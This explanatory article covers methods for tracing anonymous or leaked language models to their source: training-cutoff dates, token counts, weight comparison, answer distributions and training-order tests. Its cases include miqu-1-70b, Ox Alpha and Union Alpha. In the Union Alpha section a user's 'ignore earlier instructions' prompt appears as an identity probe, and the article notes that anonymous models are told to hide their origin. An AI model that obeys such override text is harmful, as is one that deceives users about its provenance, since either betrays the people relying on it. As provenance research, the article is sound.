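Neither law requires disclosure of the date until which a model's knowledge is reliable or the day training ended. Since newly collected pages can be years old, an investigator should compare the European date with the end of the training data and expect most measured dates to fall before it.

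California's first-use dates could reveal more about a model's history. If a developer first used one dataset in 2023 and another in 2026, the model may be an old base model with further training on newer data. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer might give one broad date range for all its data.

### Models that share a boundary

Even an exact date can fit several versions of a model. The table shows results from Pęzik and colleagues for three groups of related models.

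| Model | Last drop in news scores | Self-reported cutoff | Refusals after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 July 2024 | September 2023 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15 July 2024 | July 2024 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22 July 2024 | October 2023 | 85% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15 July 2024 | December 2023 | 91% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 15 July 2024 | November 2024 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 September 2023 | December 2023 | 86% |
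| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 September 2023 | December 2023 | 96% |

DeepSeek built all three of its models on the V3 base model. For V3.1, it trained that base on about 840 billion more tokens so that the model could handle longer documents. The last drop still stayed in July 2024, presumably because the added text contained little about later events. A date of July 2024 therefore points to the V3 base, but an investigator can't use it to determine which of the three models they have.

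The two versions of Mistral Medium probably share a base model as well, and so do the two Llama models.

The reverse inference, from a shared boundary to a shared base, is much weaker. Pęzik and colleagues list changepoints at weekly intervals, so a shared date means that both models' scores dropped in the same week. Ten pairs of models share the date of their last drop, and in eight of those pairs the models come from different developers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, for example, shares its date with the two Mistral models but with neither of the other DeepSeek models.

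Google's Gemma 3 27B and Amazon's Nova Pro match even more closely. Both have changepoints on 26 February 2023 and 20 May 2024, and both averaged 1.11 before the first one. An investigator who knew only these numbers might think the two were versions of the same model.

### When dates can separate versions

A date can distinguish an early build from the finished model if the early build lacks a training stage with newer text. In OLMo 2, for example, the tense-based year jumped when the second stage of pretraining began. If a first-stage checkpoint had leaked, the tense test would probably have shown that it wasn't the finished base model. The test would not have shown how much of the first stage was complete, because the date barely moved within a stage.

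A company could also add a few months of recent news to a model between its anonymous preview and its official release. The preview should then fail questions about those months that the released model answers. The provider may withdraw the preview, so the investigator needs recorded answers from it to check this later.

Newer post-training can also be detectable when the effective cutoff stays the same. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 reported different cutoffs, and they also refused different shares of the questions about events after July 2024. The benchmark has about 450 such questions, so the difference between 91% and 83% is more than three times its standard error. If one of these models were released anonymously, its refusal rate would be a better guide to the version than its effective cutoff.

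Matching works only if the investigator questions the anonymous model and the known models under the same conditions, because a system prompt can change both the stated cutoff date and the refusals. If the anonymous model's knowledge cutoff matches that of a known family but its refusals match no released version, it may be an unreleased version or a released one with different instructions.

### The miqu-1-70b leak

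In January 2024, someone leaked a model that had been trained in several stages, and its developer then explained part of its history. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on or about 28 January. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. The model's performance on one benchmark approached that of GPT-4, then the leading model.

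Several clues suggested that the French company Mistral had made the model. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and the researcher Maxime Labonne wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". A quantized model stores its weights with fewer bits so it can run on cheaper hardware. Users couldn't tell whether Mistral had released the model on purpose or someone else had leaked it.

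Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. He said Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as the company had access to its full computing cluster, and that "the pretraining finished on the day of Mistral 7B release".

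Mistral 7B came out on 27 September 2023, so the statement gives a latest date for the text in that stage. Meta had released Llama 2 on 18 July, which leaves at most 71 days for the retraining. Meta reports that Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022 and that some of the later data for the chat version went up to July 2023. From these dates, we can work out what each layer should show:

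| Layer | Latest possible text | Where it would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 pretraining | September 2022 | best-matching Wikipedia version, much of the older news knowledge |
| Mistral's retraining | 27 September 2023 | last drop in news scores, if the added text was recent |
| Mistral's post-training | about 28 January 2024 | self-reported cutoff, a few later facts |

Events from August 2023 would be the most useful to ask about. Llama 2 was already public by then, so any knowledge of them had to come from training done after Meta's. Knowledge of events from spring 2023 would be harder to interpret, because Mensch didn't say which version of Llama 2 Mistral started from. If it was the base version, that knowledge would also point to later training, but the chat version could have learned about those events from Meta's own examples.

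The model might also show no second boundary. Mistral could have retrained it in September 2023 on web pages from 2022, and the model's knowledge of news would then end at about the same point as Llama 2's. An investigator who found a boundary in late 2022 could not have told Mistral's model from a hobbyist's fine-tuned copy of Llama 2. Wide knowledge of news from August 2023 would have suggested a larger training effort but wouldn't have identified the company.

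Nobody seems to have published a test of these dates. People linked the model to Mistral because of its prompt format and name, and Mensch's post confirmed the link. By his account, pretraining had finished four months before the files appeared, so the date of a leak can mislead people about when a model was trained.

### Token counts and the identity of Ox Alpha

The strongest clues to the anonymous models of 2026 came from tokenizers. A company often keeps the same tokenizer for several generations of models, and services usually report how many tokens each request used.

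davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, explains how to get around hidden instructions, which add an unknown number of tokens. If "Hello" comes to 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" comes to 2,018, the extra word accounts for four. The investigator compares such differences with the output of public tokenizers. In a test with 17 strings, Pony Alpha's counts matched the tokenizer of Zhipu's GLM-4 on 16. Qwen2.5 matched on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on 10 each.

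Many strings gave the same count with every tokenizer, so the match depended mostly on a few unusual ones. A pair of control markers from GLM's own format came to two tokens for Pony Alpha and GLM-4 but six or eight for the others. Only a string of emoji failed to match GLM-4, which davedean took as a possible sign of a newer tokenizer. The method can identify a family of tokenizers but can't distinguish between two GLM versions. davedean correctly settled on GLM-5 because people expected its release that month.

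Developers used similar methods on Ox Alpha. The developer unclecode wrote modelprint, a tool that sends nine test requests to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, reports that six of the nine responses matched GLM-5.3, including all four token counts. The best candidate from any other company matched at most two of those counts. But unclecode warned that a match shows only that two models share infrastructure, because a company can run different models on the same system.

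According to 极客公园, developers also found that Ox Alpha resembled GLM-5.3 in its error messages for wrong settings and in how it organized its answers with random variation switched off. But Ox Alpha accepted images and video, while GLM-5.3 was mainly a text model, so some suspected it was an unreleased multimodal version.

Token counts also misled some people. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* describes how a match to OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer shifted speculation toward Microsoft's MAI 2. Zhipu had built the tokenizer for its earlier GLM-4 models partly from cl100k_base, so a test with mostly English text could easily fail to distinguish the two tokenizers.

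TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the answer on 27 August. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* adds that it was the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series. (Z.ai is the company's newer name.)

The token counts had therefore pointed to the right company, and the image and video support had correctly suggested a new model. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* compares the new model with an earlier relative, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion and uses 18 billion. The new model also combines two kinds of attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another) and has a built-in image encoder. An investigator who took the tokenizer match as proof that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3 would have named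 the wrong model.

The clues that Riley and 极客公园 describe don't include a knowledge cutoff. One probably wouldn't have helped much, because Zhipu released GLM-5.3 only six days before Ox Alpha appeared. Two models that one company finishes so close together could easily have training data that ends in the same month, even if their base models differ.

### Conflicting guesses about Union Alpha

Union Alpha, which OpenRouter listed on 16 September, was harder to identify. AI前线 collected users' guesses soon after the launch, and users working from token counts alone arrived at three different model families. One user assigned the model to Qwen, and another found its tokenizer identical to the one GLM models had used since GLM-5. A third found that 13 of 21 short tests matched Llama 3, but repeating an input sometimes gave a different count. That user suspected the provider was scrambling the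 counts, though a metering fault could have the same effect.

The other clues conflicted too:

- **Writing style.** Several users thought the model wrote like GPT and suspected an unreleased GPT-6 model.
- **Its own answer.** When one user told it to ignore earlier instructions and name its maker, it answered ChatGPT and OpenAI.
- **Context window.** It could handle 262,144 tokens at once. Critics of the GLM theory expected about a million from a new GLM model.
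- **Refusals.** It answered politically sensitive questions directly in Chinese and English, which led some users to rule out Chinese companies. One of them suggested Mistral instead.

AI前线 considers such evidence weak. Developers can change how a model refuses, and a system prompt can disguise its style. Companies usually tell anonymous models to hide or obscure their origin, so a model's direct answer about its maker proves little.

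A knowledge cutoff came up only in passing this time, when one tester on Reddit guessed from the model's answers that its knowledge ended around early 2026. Even if accurate, the guess could hardly narrow the list of candidates. The training data could still have ended in spring or summer 2026, so a relative of GPT-6 Astra, which has an April 2026 cutoff, would fit well. The suspected new models from Zhipu and Mistral had no reported cutoffs to compare it with. The guess mainly counted against models from 2025, which few people had proposed.

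No company had claimed Union Alpha when AI前线 published its survey.

### Comparing weights directly

An investigator with two models' weights can compare them without querying either model. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models that started separately have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. But a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly.

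A simple measure is the cosine similarity between two matching blocks of weights, *a* and *b*:

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

Identical blocks have a similarity of 1. Unrelated blocks of *n* weights have a similarity close to 0 if their positive and negative values roughly balance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, so chance would rarely give a similarity above 0.001. A similarity of 0.1 after long retraining would still be clear evidence of a shared origin.

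The miqu-1-70b weights could be compared with Llama 2's because both were public. Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value, so the comparison could still test Mensch's account of the model's origin, and much more directly than any date could. Outsiders could not check whether the leaked model was also the one behind a Mistral service, because they didn't have that service's weights.

Comparing weights can also distinguish between checkpoints. A file that exactly matches one checkpoint is a copy of it, and if it matches none, the investigator can find the closest one. Suppose a developer post-trains two assistants from one base model, and someone leaks a modified copy of the second. The leaked weights should share the second assistant's changes from the base, even though all three models have the same effective cutoff.

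Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the neighboring layers to match. The model gives the same answers as before, but comparing the weights one by one no longer shows that it is a copy. The investigator first has to pair the units again, for example by checking which ones respond to the same texts.

### Comparing short answers

For a hosted model, the investigator can compare answers instead. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers. The method doesn't need long texts, word probabilities or the developer's help. Bruckner developed it for customers who want to check that a reseller is running the model it advertises.

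The formula for evidence per question shows why such short answers can be enough. Suppose one version of a model answers "7" 60% of the time when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and a later version does so 45% of the time. If the investigator records only whether the answer is "7", each answer from the first version provides about 0.045 nats of evidence on average. About 66 answers would give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first version, even if both versions know the same news.

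This comparison needs a reference model run under the same settings and instructions, so it can't identify an unreleased model by itself, but it can check an identification once the model is released. Anyone who had recorded enough of Ox Alpha's answers in August could compare them with answers from the weights Zhipu released to see whether the preview and the released model behaved alike.

### Testing for a known training order

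A developer who recorded the order in which a model was trained on its texts can use that order as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. A language model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, though traces of both remain. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which older writing shows through the newer.

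The test has three steps:

1. Take many examples from the known training run and note the position of each one in the training order.
2. Measure how probable the unknown model finds each example.
3. Calculate the correlation between position and probability.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, but if the developer shuffled the data at random, the easy ones are not concentrated at the end. A model with no connection to the run should therefore show a correlation near zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n* for *n* examples. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, and the chance of an unrelated model scoring that high would be less than one in a billion.

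Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong had at most about a one in 100 million probability of occurring by chance. They also tested whether they could identify a text's source from the text alone. This took several hundred thousand tokens without any retraining, but only a few hundred when they repeated the last part of the original training with the data in a different order and compared the resulting models.

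The order of the training examples could also help place an early checkpoint within a run, though this goes beyond what they tested. A checkpoint saved halfway through hasn't been trained on the second half's examples, so the probabilities it assigns to examples should rise with their position in the first half and show no such trend in the second. Unlike a date, this signal doesn't depend on when anyone wrote the text.

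Outsiders can run the test only on models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published the training order. For a leaked commercial model, its developer would have to run the test. Two assistants built on the same finished base model would both match that model's training order, so the developer would still need to compare their weights or answers to tell them apart.
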